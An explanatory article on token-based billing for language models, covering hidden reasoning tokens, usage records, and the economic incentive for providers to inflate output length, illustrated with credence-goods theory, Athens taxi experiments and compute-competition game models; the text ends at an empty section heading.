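# Token-based billing and the incentive to inflate AI output and reasoning length

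## How AI services charge by the token, and what the buyer can see

Token-based billing is the usual way to charge for access to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that runs the model, called the provider, counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model reads and writes for a customer and charges a fixed price for each. Software developers pay this way when their programs send requests to a model. In 2026, some of the AI tools that businesses buy for their staff also switched to token-based billing.

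Token billing is simple when the customer can read everything the model writes. But current models often generate a lot of working text before they answer, and the leading providers charge for that text at the same rate as the answer without showing it to the buyer. A provider therefore earns more when its model writes more, and the buyer cannot easily tell whether the extra text was useful, or even whether the model wrote as much as the provider billed for. Some researchers think this gives providers an incentive to pad the text. It is harder to establish whether providers act on that incentive, partly because longer reasoning often does produce better answers.

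### Tokens, prices and the usage record

Before a language model processes text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. This is called tokenisation. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several, so "tokenisation" might become "token" plus "isation". The same text can often be split in more than one way, and the number of tokens may differ even though the text looks identical on screen. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, though this varies by language and type of content.

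The model then writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. That token is added to the text and the step repeats, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 steps. The process ends when the software picks the stop token, which marks the end of the output and never appears on the screen, or when the output reaches a limit set by the buyer or the provider. The length of a response depends on how probable the stop token is at each step and is not fixed in advance. That probability comes largely from training, which the provider controls.

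Providers charge less for input tokens than for output tokens, because their hardware can process all the input tokens together but must produce output tokens in sequence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list showed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic charged $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, the same ratio of five to one. There is a sound case for charging by the token, because a customer who wants a long report uses more of the provider's hardware than one who wants a date, and therefore pays more.

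The same loop produces reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer. It restates the problem, tries an approach, checks an intermediate result, and perhaps abandons that approach for another. The first attempt at a proof or an awkward software bug is often poor, and the extra text gives the model room for a second. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a single request may use anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem's difficulty.

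With each response, the provider returns a usage record that lists token counts. In OpenAI's sample record for developers, a request with 75 input tokens led to 1,186 output tokens. Of these, 1,024 were reasoning, which leaves 162 for everything else, including the answer. Reasoning takes up an even larger share of the sample in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide, at 312 of 348 output tokens. Providers generate these records with their own software and bill from them. Anthropic calls the output count in its record the "authoritative total used for billing".

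### One bill, worked through

Under OpenAI's published formula, a token charge is the sum of the input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, each multiplied by its rate per million. Cached input is text that the provider has kept from an earlier request and does not have to process again. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a request with 500 fresh input tokens and 2,000 cached ones, to which the model responds with 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. At the standard price of GPT-6.2 Astra, the bill is as follows.

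| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 500 | $8.00 | $0.0040 |
| Cached input | 2,000 | $0.40 | $0.0008 |
| Reasoning | 3,000 | $40.00 | $0.1200 |
| Visible answer | 300 | $40.00 | $0.0120 |
| Total | 5,800 | | $0.1368 |

The customer pays nearly 14 cents for this request. The roughly 225 words they read cost 1.2 cents, while the reasoning cost 12 cents, or 88% of the charge. If the model had reasoned for twice as long and given the same answer, the bill would have been 25.68 cents, and the customer would have seen no difference on the screen. Companies send requests by the million, and a million like this one cost $136,800, including $120,000 for reasoning that no one at the company will read.

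Even the figure for the visible answer is approximate. The forum user who worked through the case noted that the reported total can be slightly higher because the output count may include other tokens the buyer does not see. Anthropic likewise describes subtracting the reasoning tokens from the total as a way to "approximate" the remainder.

A buyer can also pay and get no answer. Developers can cap the output of a request, and the cap covers reasoning and answer together. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, generation stops, and OpenAI warns that the buyer may then owe for input and reasoning "without receiving a visible response". The company advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens, which would cost a dollar at Astra's output price if a request used them all.

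### What comes back to the buyer

None of the three largest American providers returns the raw reasoning of its current models. OpenAI offers a summary to developers who ask for one, sometimes only after they have verified their organisation. Google provides "thought summaries" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models if the developer switches on an option; otherwise it returns only the answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* guide, no setting returns the raw text. The buyer gets either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field, which is the default on the newest Claude models. On several of them, a request that tries to get the reasoning into the answer may be refused with the label "reasoning_extraction".

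All three charge for the full reasoning regardless. Google says it bases its price on the full thoughts the model generates to produce the summary, even though it outputs only the summary. Anthropic doesn't charge for the summary itself, and hiding it speeds up the response but doesn't lower the price. Some Claude models also write short progress notes between steps of a long task, and the buyer receives a condensed version of each note but pays for its original length.

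Buyers can also pay for hidden reasoning again as input. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the buyer's software sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. On recent Claude models, this earlier reasoning stays in the conversation by default and counts as input on every later turn. On Claude Opus 5.5, 3,000 reasoning tokens cost 6 cents to generate and then 1.2 cents per later turn, or a small fraction of a cent if they come from the cache. Google has a comparable mechanism and warns that its encrypted "thought signatures" add to the input charge.

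Buyers cannot reproduce the billed count of reasoning tokens from what any of the three providers shows them, so the provider's usage record is their only evidence for it. Anthropic warns that counting the tokens in a summary gives the wrong number. The encrypted copy contains the full text, but only the provider can decrypt it. Google's *Understand and count tokens* page says that its token-counting tool works on the input, and that developers have to read the usage record for the output.

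The visible part of a bill is easier to check, because the buyer has the text of the answer and can run a tokeniser over it if a suitable one is available. But the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and the text does not show which tokens the model used. Some services can return a list of the answer's tokens with their probabilities, which would show this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide instructs developers to remove that option whenever reasoning is on, and reasoning cannot be switched off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Providers also add their own instructions to the input. Anthropic inserts 286 tokens when a developer gives Claude Opus 5.5 access to tools such as a search engine, though it publishes this figure, and a developer can get an estimate of the whole input before sending the request.

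A buyer who sees only the question and the answer may struggle to tell whether the reported amount of reasoning is about right. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested small neural networks on a version of this task, using reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model that shows its working, on mathematical, coding, medical and general problems. The networks' predictions fell within 25% of the true length in 20 to 29% of cases. Larger predictors may well do better, but two honestly reported runs of the same request can differ widely in length, and no predictor can remove that variation.

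Usage records can be wrong by accident. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the records for a batch of requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite left out the count of thinking tokens, although the responses carried signatures showing that thinking had taken place. The same program got complete records from two older Gemini models. This single report does not establish that Google charged the wrong amount, but it does show how much a buyer depends on these records. Without the count, the user's software could no longer track its spending on reasoning or stop when a budget ran out.

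Buyers have some control over how much they spend. They can set a strict cap on output. Each provider also offers a reasoning effort setting that makes the model reason more or less before it answers, but Anthropic describes its own as soft guidance that doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens. Buyers often can't turn reasoning off on the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reject requests to do so. A cap prevents a runaway bill but may cut off the answer, and it doesn't help the buyer check whether reasoning billed as 3,000 tokens really used 2,000.

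OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, is more open. It returns the reasoning text by default when the model makes it available, and charges for it as output. Buyers can then at least compare the length of the text with the number of tokens billed.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries with its Claude 4 models and told customers that the billed token count would not match the visible one. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the notice and called this "frustrating".

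### Why providers hide the reasoning

The most serious reason for withholding reasoning text is the risk of copying. A competitor can train its own model on the output of a stronger one, and step-by-step reasoning is better training material than bare answers because it shows both the method and the result. Sun and colleagues list the theft of models and working procedures among the risks of publishing this text. They add that when a service coordinates several models, the traces would also reveal how the provider divides up the work and which tools it uses.

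Safety is another reason to hide a model's reasoning. Someone who wants a model to break its rules could read the reasoning behind a refusal and look for wording that avoids one. The reasoning may also contain material that the model would leave out of its answer. Anthropic lists "preventing misuse" as a purpose of its summaries, which could cover both these dangers and copying. It separately encrypts some passages for safety reasons.

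Another reason to hide reasoning traces is that they are long and repetitive, with many abandoned attempts and occasional falsehoods, and most customers would rather not read them. Hiding them also lets a provider change models, prompts or tools without disrupting its customers' software. It can protect privacy too, because a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may have given it confidential instructions or personal records, and raw reasoning can repeat these to the chatbot's users.

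Untidiness and privacy justify hiding the reasoning by default and keeping it from the public, but they do not explain why a paying business cannot see it on request. The risk of copying does, because that business might be a competitor. This reason is the most likely to last, and Sun and colleagues build on it. They assume that commercial services will not fully disclose their hidden steps, and look for ways to check a bill without exposing those steps. All these reasons concern the content of the reasoning, not how to charge for it, so a company could keep every word secret and still sell answers at a fixed price.

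### Inflated quantity and lowered quality

Sun and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Maryland, stated the problem in its most general form. They use the term "commercial opaque LLM services" for services that return a final output, hide the steps that led to it, and charge for those steps. The four OpenAI models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, generated between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every token of the answer. The provider of such a service can harm the buyer in two ways, by inflating the amount of work on the bill or by lowering the quality of the work while charging the same price.

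They put both into one formula. Let *T* be the number of tokens the model really generated and *T′* the number on the bill. Let *q* be the value of a token from the model that the buyer ordered, and *q\** the value of a token from the model that actually ran. For calls to outside tools, such as web searches, let *C*, *C′*, *r* and *r\** stand for the same four quantities. The provider's extra profit is then

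*P* = (*T′q* + *C′r*) − (*Tq\** + *Cr\**)

An honest provider reports the true numbers and runs the model it sold, so the two brackets are equal and *P*, which excludes ordinary profit, is zero. Suppose instead that the provider bills for 3,600 tokens but generates only 3,000, using a cheaper model whose tokens are worth half as much. With *q* set at 1 and no tool calls, *P* is 3,600 − 1,500, or 2,100. Over-reporting, which is billing for more tokens than the model generated, accounts for 600 of that. Model substitution, which is serving a cheaper model than the one the buyer pays for, accounts for the other 1,500.

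The paper also describes a subtler way of raising the quantity, called covert lengthening. A provider can add filler to the reasoning, or slip in an instruction to think in as many steps as possible, and then count the resulting tokens correctly. The formula doesn't capture this. If the model generates 6,000 tokens where 3,000 would have done, *T′* equals *T* and *P* is still zero, although the buyer pays twice as much for the reasoning. The formula bases the fair charge on the actual number of tokens, whether or not the model needed them all. It also assumes the provider sells tokens at cost. If each token carries a profit margin, the provider also profits from needless tokens that it counts correctly.

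Services that use several models for one task, often called agents, can waste tokens in more ways that are hard to detect. One model may split a job into needlessly small parts and hand each to another. The models may also exchange long messages that contribute little, or run unnecessary searches. Every exchange uses tokens, but the customer typically sees only the finished product. Inflation is also hard to define in these systems, because a cautious design with many double checks and a wasteful one can produce similar bills.

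*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a position paper, shows that much of what customers pay for is hidden from them and that a dishonest provider could exploit this. It does not document any provider doing so, and it attributes the risk more to the pursuit of profit and the structure of the services than to malice. The formula also leaves out the reputation and contracts that a company with large business customers could lose.

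### From flat subscriptions to metering

For years, many people who used AI at work did not have to think about tokens. They or their employers paid a flat monthly fee, and the provider bore the cost of long reasoning, which gave it a reason to keep reasoning short. That began to change in 2026, as AI tools took on longer tasks and the most active users came to cost far more to serve than occasional ones. In June, GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's software code, moved its coding assistant Copilot from a flat subscription to metered use. Anthropic made a similar change for business customers, and its Enterprise plans were "consumption-based" by the time it released Claude Fable 5 that month, as the news site Yellow noted in *Claude Fable 5 Costs Double Opus But Stays Free Until June 22*.

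In an example from Anthropic, a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens and generates 15,000, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The input costs 25 cents, the output 37.5 cents, and the use of Anthropic's computers for the hour another 8 cents, for a total of 70.5 cents. If the model wrote twice as much in that hour, the session would cost $1.08. A customer paying a flat fee would not notice the difference, but a metered customer would pay the extra 37.5 cents for every such hour, for each of its programmers.

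Buyers do not always see the tokens they are paying for. Many services sell credits instead. When Sun and colleagues surveyed providers of AI agents in 2025, Manus was offering 1,900 credits a month for $19, enough for two or three complex tasks. They observed that customers of such plans could rarely work out what a single task had cost. Similarly, a business that buys Claude through Anthropic's own service on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud pays in "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. Anthropic calculates the token charge, converts it into units and reports the total every hour. Anthropic's console provides a breakdown, but Amazon's invoice combines all the charges in a single line.

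## Why payment per token can reward longer output

A business that sends a request to a language model lets the provider decide how much work the request needs. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which the principal (here the buyer) hands over a job and the agent (the provider) does it. Their interests differ because the buyer wants a good answer at a low price, while the provider earns a margin on every token.

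Moral hazard occurs when a seller gains from actions that the buyer pays for but cannot observe. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to token billing, where only the provider observes how the model generates an output. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) also describes the resulting incentive to lengthen outputs. The incentive is stronger in some conditions than in others, and in a few the provider has an incentive to shorten outputs instead.

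### Three ways to profit from a buyer who cannot check

Reasoning tokens resemble what economists call credence goods, goods and services whose seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) combines earlier work on these markets into a single model and uses car repair as one example. A driver whose car starts again knows that the problem is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or just some oil. Similarly, a correct answer that follows 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning does not show whether 2,000 would have been enough.

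A dishonest mechanic can exploit this ignorance in three ways. Replacing an engine that only needed oil is overtreatment. Adding oil and billing for a new engine is overcharging. Adding oil to a car that needed a new engine is undertreatment. For an AI provider, needlessly long reasoning is overtreatment, and over-reporting tokens is overcharging. Substituting a cheaper model is overcharging if that model can handle the task and undertreatment if it can't.

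Suppose a provider charges $10 per million output tokens and it costs $6 to generate them. The provider makes a profit of $4 per million tokens, or 0.8 cents on a task that needs 2,000 tokens.

| What the provider does | Tokens generated | Tokens billed | Charge | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates what the task needs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.0¢ | 1.2¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Generates more than the task needs | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3.0¢ | 1.8¢ | 1.2¢ |
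| Bills for more than it generated | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3.0¢ | 1.2¢ | 1.8¢ |
| Runs a model that costs half as much | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.0¢ | 0.6¢ | 1.4¢ |

Lengthening the answer raises profit by half, but it is the least profitable of the three abuses because the provider has to generate the extra tokens. Dulleck and Kerschbamer conclude from this difference in cost that overtreatment is generally an issue only where overcharging is not feasible. Mechanics whose customers never see the old parts can bill for replacements they never made. If customers ask for the old parts, the mechanic has to replace something, and an unnecessary replacement becomes the best remaining way to cheat.

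By this logic, a provider that is willing to falsify its usage records, and is confident that nobody can check them, has no reason to lengthen its model's output or reasoning. Lengthening suits a provider that fears an audit, or one that would not lie about token counts but is willing to keep a default setting that produces more text than needed. It is also easier to defend, because long reasoning looks like care, and sometimes is, while a false record looks like fraud once someone finds it. If auditors learned to verify token counts, they would stop false reporting, which is more profitable, but not unnecessary length.

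Dulleck and Kerschbamer also work out which prices would keep a seller honest. When customers can verify what they received but not what they needed, the seller must earn the same profit on every treatment so that it has no reason to prefer one. Per-token prices don't meet this condition. The provider in the table would earn 0.8 cents on either answer if it charged 2.0 cents for the short one and 2.6 cents for the long one, but at $10 per million tokens it charges 3.0 cents for the long one.

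In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can correct this without a regulator. Customers infer from a seller's prices which treatment the seller would rather supply, and they choose sellers whose prices give no reason to cheat. This requires customers to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. It is even stronger for AI services, because buyers know the price of a token but rarely know what the provider spends to generate it.

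### Detours and false fares in Athens

Taxi rides provide unusually clear evidence of how sellers respond to such incentives, because each ride has a shortest route and a correct fare. A mechanic who replaces a sound part may just be cautious, but a driver's long detour on a clear day is hard to explain innocently. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) relied on this in a field experiment in Athens, reported in *What Drives Taxi Drivers*. Five undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes, according to Balafoutas's summary, *Don't get taken for a ride* (2013).

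They travelled in groups of three. One passenger only named the destination, in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but mentioned not knowing the city. The third said the same thing in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either. *What Drives Taxi Drivers* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the study based on 174 rides, describes how the researchers measured cheating. The three passengers left the same taxi stand a minute or two apart, so that traffic affected them equally, and each carried a hidden GPS device. The researchers used the recorded route to identify detours and to calculate the correct fare for the distance driven. Anything above that fare was a false charge.

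Taxi drivers had a financial reason to take detours. The daytime tariff was €0.66 per kilometre, and the researchers estimated that drivers earned about €0.37 per minute on a detour after fuel, compared with €0.16 per minute in a traffic jam. Drivers kept whatever they earned, because those who leased their taxis paid a fixed sum per shift.

Most drivers were honest, but the type of cheating matched what the passenger seemed not to know. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals, whichever language the passengers spoke. They added false charges for about 20% of apparent foreigners, who seemed not to know the tariff, but for only about 5% of other passengers.

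An AI buyer can look up the price per token, but few people know how much reasoning a task should take. When the reasoning is hidden, the buyer also can't read it or count its tokens, and has to rely on the total that the provider reports at the end.

Drivers may overcharge passengers more when someone else is paying. In a later Athens experiment of 400 rides, half the passengers asked for a receipt and told the driver that their employer would reimburse them. Quartz reported that drivers were 17% more likely to overcharge these passengers, whose fares were 7% higher. The difference came from false charges, such as the night rate during the day, rather than longer routes. A programmer using an AI tool on the company's account similarly has little personal reason to question the bill.

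Sellers respond differently to the same incentive. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that detours by New York taxi drivers were significant on average but came from a particular group who almost always took them, while other drivers almost never did. If AI companies differ as much, proof that one of them pads its output would be weak evidence that the others do.

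Unlike a taxi driver, who will probably never see a tourist again, an AI provider hopes to keep a business customer for years. The driver also decides alone and keeps the extra fare. At an AI company, lengthening answers on purpose would probably involve several salaried employees, any of whom might object or tell a journalist. On the other hand, one change to a default setting can affect millions of answers at once. The taxi experiments show that some sellers exploit a meter when they can, but they don't measure how often AI companies do.

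### When a longer answer pays

A longer answer earns more profit, but customers may respond to the higher bill by requesting fewer answers. The provider in the table earns 0.8 cents from each 2,000-token answer and 1.2 cents from each 3,000-token answer. If a customer requested 900 answers at the old length, the provider earned $7.20, and it would earn the same from 600 answers at the new length. Lengthening answers therefore raises profit as long as the number requested falls by less than a third.

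This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the margin. If the provider earned $1 per million tokens instead of $4, both profits would shrink by the same proportion, and it would still need to keep two thirds of its requests. At a constant margin per token, profit depends only on how many tokens the provider sells. Doubling the length of every answer raises profit if requests fall by less than half, and adding 10% raises profit if requests fall by less than about 9%.

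A provider gains nothing from longer answers if the customer's budget is fixed. With $1,000, a business can buy 50,000 answers at 2 cents each or 33,333 longer ones at 3 cents, and the provider makes a $400 profit either way. But the business gets a third fewer answers when they are longer, which is a reason to look for another provider.

Busy hardware has a similar effect. Suppose a provider's computers can generate 6 million tokens an hour and customers want all of them. The provider can supply 3,000 short answers or 2,000 long ones, and earns $24 either way. But the long answers leave 1,000 requests unserved, and some of those customers may not return. Each additional request may also bring in some profit on its input tokens, which makes short answers more profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe the same effect in taxis. The fixed fee at the start of a ride encourages drivers to find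 new passengers, and a detour costs the driver a lot at peak times but almost nothing when business is slow. When a provider's computers would otherwise be idle, extra tokens cost it little more than electricity, because it has already paid for the hardware. The added profit on a lengthened answer is then closer to 1 cent than to 0.4 cents.

Under a flat subscription, longer answers raise the provider's costs but not its revenue. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks for 1,000 answers. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers cost the provider $12 and leave a profit of $8. At 3,000 tokens each, the cost rises to $18 and the profit falls to $2. The customer now risks getting answers that are too short. Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the example of American health maintenance organisations, which care for their members at a fixed price per person and have faced complaints that they give cheap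 treatment to patients who need expensive treatment. A subscription can similarly lead an AI provider to skimp on reasoning.

A metered buyer that tracks its cost per completed task will see it rise from 2 to 3 cents, or by $10,000 across a million tasks. A buyer that compares only list prices can easily choose the more expensive provider. A rival that charges $9 per million tokens looks 10% cheaper, but if its model uses 3,000 tokens for the same task, each answer costs 2.7 cents instead of 2.

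Delay also limits length, particularly when someone is waiting for the answer. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, an extra 1,000 tokens add ten seconds to an answer. This matters less for work that runs overnight, where a customer may not notice an extra hour.

### A game between providers

The argument so far has assumed that buyers cannot see what they are paying for. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that waste can arise without deception. Test-time compute is the computation a provider uses while answering a request, for example for longer reasoning or several attempts at the same question. In the paper's model, providers count tokens honestly, and buyers know the average price and quality of each service.

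In the model, several providers compete for one type of task, such as solving maths problems. Each chooses how much compute to use. More compute brings an average quality *q*, measured in money, that is at least as high, but it also raises the provider's cost *c* and the price *p*. The buyer's value is what remains after paying:

*V* = *q* − *p*

The provider's utility, or profit, is its share of the market, *s*, multiplied by what it earns on each request:

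*U* = *s* × (*p* − *c*)

Using more compute increases the term in brackets, under the model's assumption that profit per request always rises with compute, but it may reduce *s*, because buyers prefer providers that offer more value. Welfare, the total benefit to society, is *q* − *c* for each request served. It excludes the price, which only moves money from the buyer to the provider.

In one example of how payment per token can go wrong, two providers each have a low and a high compute mode and charge 25% more than their costs. The buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents.

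| Provider and mode | Accuracy | Worth to buyer | Cost | Price | Buyer's value | Profit if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $1.40 | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $1.90 | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 |

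Provider 2 can offer the buyer at most 37.5 cents of value. Provider 1 offers more than that in both modes, so it wins the business either way and picks the high mode, which earns it 25 cents instead of 6.25 cents. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the buyer but cost 75 cents to produce, so total welfare falls from $1.15 to $0.80. Provider 1 gains 18.75 cents and the buyer loses 53.75 cents.

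The buyer knows all this and still chooses Provider 1, because Provider 2 offers less value. Only a stronger rival would make Provider 1 use its low mode. If Provider 2 could offer 60 cents of value, for example, Provider 1 would lose the buyer by staying in its high mode.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If providers take turns adjusting their compute to earn more, the market eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing only its own choice. When buyers always pick the best value, the provider capable of offering the most value serves every request at this equilibrium (Theorem 2). It uses the highest compute level *θ* for which *V*₁(*θ*) > *V*₂\*, where *V*₁(*θ*) is the value it gives buyers at that level and *V*₂\* is the most value the runner-up can provide. The larger its lead over the runner-up, the more compute it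 can waste. Another theorem extends the result to buyers who make occasional mistakes, provided that they judge value well enough.

The researchers measure the waste with a ratio called the price of anarchy, which divides the highest welfare that the providers' compute choices could produce by the welfare at equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means no waste. In the two-provider example, the ratio is 1.15 divided by 0.80, or about 1.44.

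To see how large the ratio might be with real models, they simulated several markets. In one, nine providers each ran a different small Llama or Qwen model and competed to answer GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A provider could have its model write up to 64 answers to a question, and a scoring program picked the best, but the buyer paid for all of them. The price of anarchy was 1.19, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 19% inefficiency. It means that the market lost 16% of the welfare it could have produced. In a similar market of three providers with reasoning models, the loss was only about 0.6%.

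### How much depends on the assumptions

Buyers in these simulations do not always choose the best offer. The parameter *β* sets how well they judge value. At the main setting of 1,000, a buyer is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one provider as another if the first provider's offer is better by a tenth of a cent per question. At 200, the buyer is only 1.2 times as likely. The researchers took their main setting from experiments on how people play simple games, and reported results for other settings in an appendix. Results for the nine-provider market differ widely across settings.

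| Buyers' judgement (*β*) | Answers written per question | Price per 1,000 questions | Welfare per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | $1.60 | $4.70 |
| 1,000 | 16 | $1.20 | $5.80 |
| 100,000 | 4 | $0.33 | $7.20 |

The paper's proposed auction, with two answers per question, would achieve the highest possible welfare, $7.30. This exceeds the $5.80 by more than 19% because the auction also sends every question to the best provider. Buyers who judge value almost perfectly therefore lose hardly anything. Most of the waste in this market comes from buyers who don't react to small differences in value, rather than from one provider's lead over the others. Real buyers may well be worse judges than the model assumes, because they have to estimate quality for their own tasks and cannot see the reasoning. Large companies that test several models on their own work may be better judges.

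The assumption that profit always rises with compute holds for a metered provider with spare hardware but fails for flat subscriptions. The model also has no limit on capacity, so no customer has to wait. The 25% margin matters much less. When the researchers tried margins of 5% and 15%, providers in the nine-provider market chose the same amount of compute because, as in the simple calculation above, a smaller margin reduces the profit on short and long answers by the same proportion.

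Fixed prices matter more. Providers in the game choose how much compute to use but cannot change the rate they charge for it. If Provider 1 in the example could set its own price, it could run the low mode, charge $1.02, and make a profit of 77 cents, while still leaving the buyer slightly better off than Provider 2 would. In the high mode, it could charge at most about $1.42, for a profit of 42 cents. It would therefore choose the low mode, and no compute would be wasted, although the buyer would do worse than before.

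A provider with a strong lead can therefore profit more by raising its price than by giving long answers. In practice, it can only do this roughly, because providers normally charge one rate per token for each model, whatever the task, while a provider's lead over rivals may be large for tax questions and small for software bugs. The game describes a market where providers can adjust the length of the reasoning for each task but not the price, which seems a fair description of how AI companies sell access today.

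The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The results are sensitive to the value the researchers assigned to a correct answer, which was about 0.8 cents in the main simulation. The paper describes this as the value of one percentage point of accuracy, but its results only fit if it is the value of a fully correct answer. When the researchers halved the figure, providers wrote 32 answers per question and welfare was $2.25 per 1,000 questions, out of a possible $3.63. The researchers acknowledge that the model also gives every buyer the same valuation and leaves out reputation, reliability and customer support.

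The simulations used only small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which cost between 6.5 and 20 cents per million tokens, compared with $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The reasoning results are the most limited. The researchers could not set how long these models reasoned, so they generated 32 answers to each question and sorted them into five groups by length. They also discarded answers with almost no reasoning and those longer than 2,048 tokens, which left 58.5% of the answers on GSM8K and only 3.1% on AIME, a much harder maths competition. The loss of 0.6% therefore comes from short reasoning on easy problems, and is a poor guide to services whose models may reason for tens of thousands of tokens.

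## How long outputs and reasoning have become, and what the extra tokens buy

In 2023, a leading language model answered difficult science questions in a few hundred tokens each. By April 2025, the best reasoning models used more than 7,000 tokens per question on the same questions, but they also got far more of them right, so the growth alone does not show that providers were padding.

### Growth on the same questions

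Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, recorded the average length of output per question, including reasoning, for dozens of models released between mid-2023 and April 2025. It used three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), and OTIS Mock AIME (which imitates an American school maths contest). The questions stayed the same, so harder questions cannot explain why outputs grew longer. The table shows some of OpenAI's models, with their accuracy in brackets.

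| Model | Release | GPQA Diamond | MATH, hardest level | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 216 (31%) | 349 (23%) | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 565 (47%) | 615 (47%) | 752 (7%) |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 797 (67%) | 1,300 (83%) | 3,812 (38%) |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | September 2024 | 2,990 (50%) | 3,640 (82%) | 8,308 (31%) |
| o3, high effort (reasoning) | April 2025 | 7,607 (82%) | 3,219 (98%) | 13,525 (84%) |

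Even models without a separate reasoning stage wrote more over time. GPT-4.1 used 3.7 times as many tokens as GPT-4 on both tests they share. The increase was much larger for reasoning models. On the science questions, o3 used 35 times as many tokens as GPT-4. But newer models did not always write more. On MATH, o3 used 12% fewer tokens than o1-preview and scored 98%, compared with 82% for o1-preview.

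Epoch AI estimated that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold per year, and *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as evidence of rising costs. However, the reasoning models in Epoch AI's data came out within about seven months of each other, which is a short period for estimating an annual rate.

More recent measurements are mixed. On OckBench, a test of 200 maths, coding and science problems that counts tokens as well as correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens per problem. Its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,481 with nearly the same accuracy (83.0%, compared with 84.5% for Opus 4.6). gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about another Epoch AI analysis, describes a similar drop at OpenAI. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used 43 million tokens on a set of university-level maths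 problems and solved about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached the same score with 5 million.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 model used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and scored 6 points higher on the Intelligence Index, a combination of tests that the company runs on every major model. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's average output per index task. These averages are useful for comparing models at one time but less useful for following a trend, because the company keeps replacing the tests. The index was at version 4.1 in June, and by November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* was using version 5.0.1, with nine tests. If the average rose between versions, the reason might be that the new tasks are longer.

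*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that for buyers who wanted higher performance, larger models and additional reasoning had offset the fall in unit prices and had sometimes raised the total cost.

### Reasoning's share of the cost

Reasoning now accounts for most of the cost of answering a hard question. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) analysed 151 test runs on seven benchmarks, using prices from late May 2026. In the runs with reasoning, reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the total cost, including input. The share exceeded 99% in several runs with leading models.

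These benchmarks ask one question at a time, but a coding agent calls the model repeatedly, and the model reads the growing record of the task on each call. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured costs on software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level. The average task cost 27 cents at low effort, including 17 cents for input, and $1.24 at extra-high effort, including 60 cents for input. The paper also cites *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which found that coding agents use more input than output tokens.

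Reasoning therefore makes up a smaller share of an agent's bill, but more effort still raises both the reasoning charge and the rest of the bill. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 14.7 calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high effort, and each additional call meant paying to process the record again.

### What longer reasoning buys

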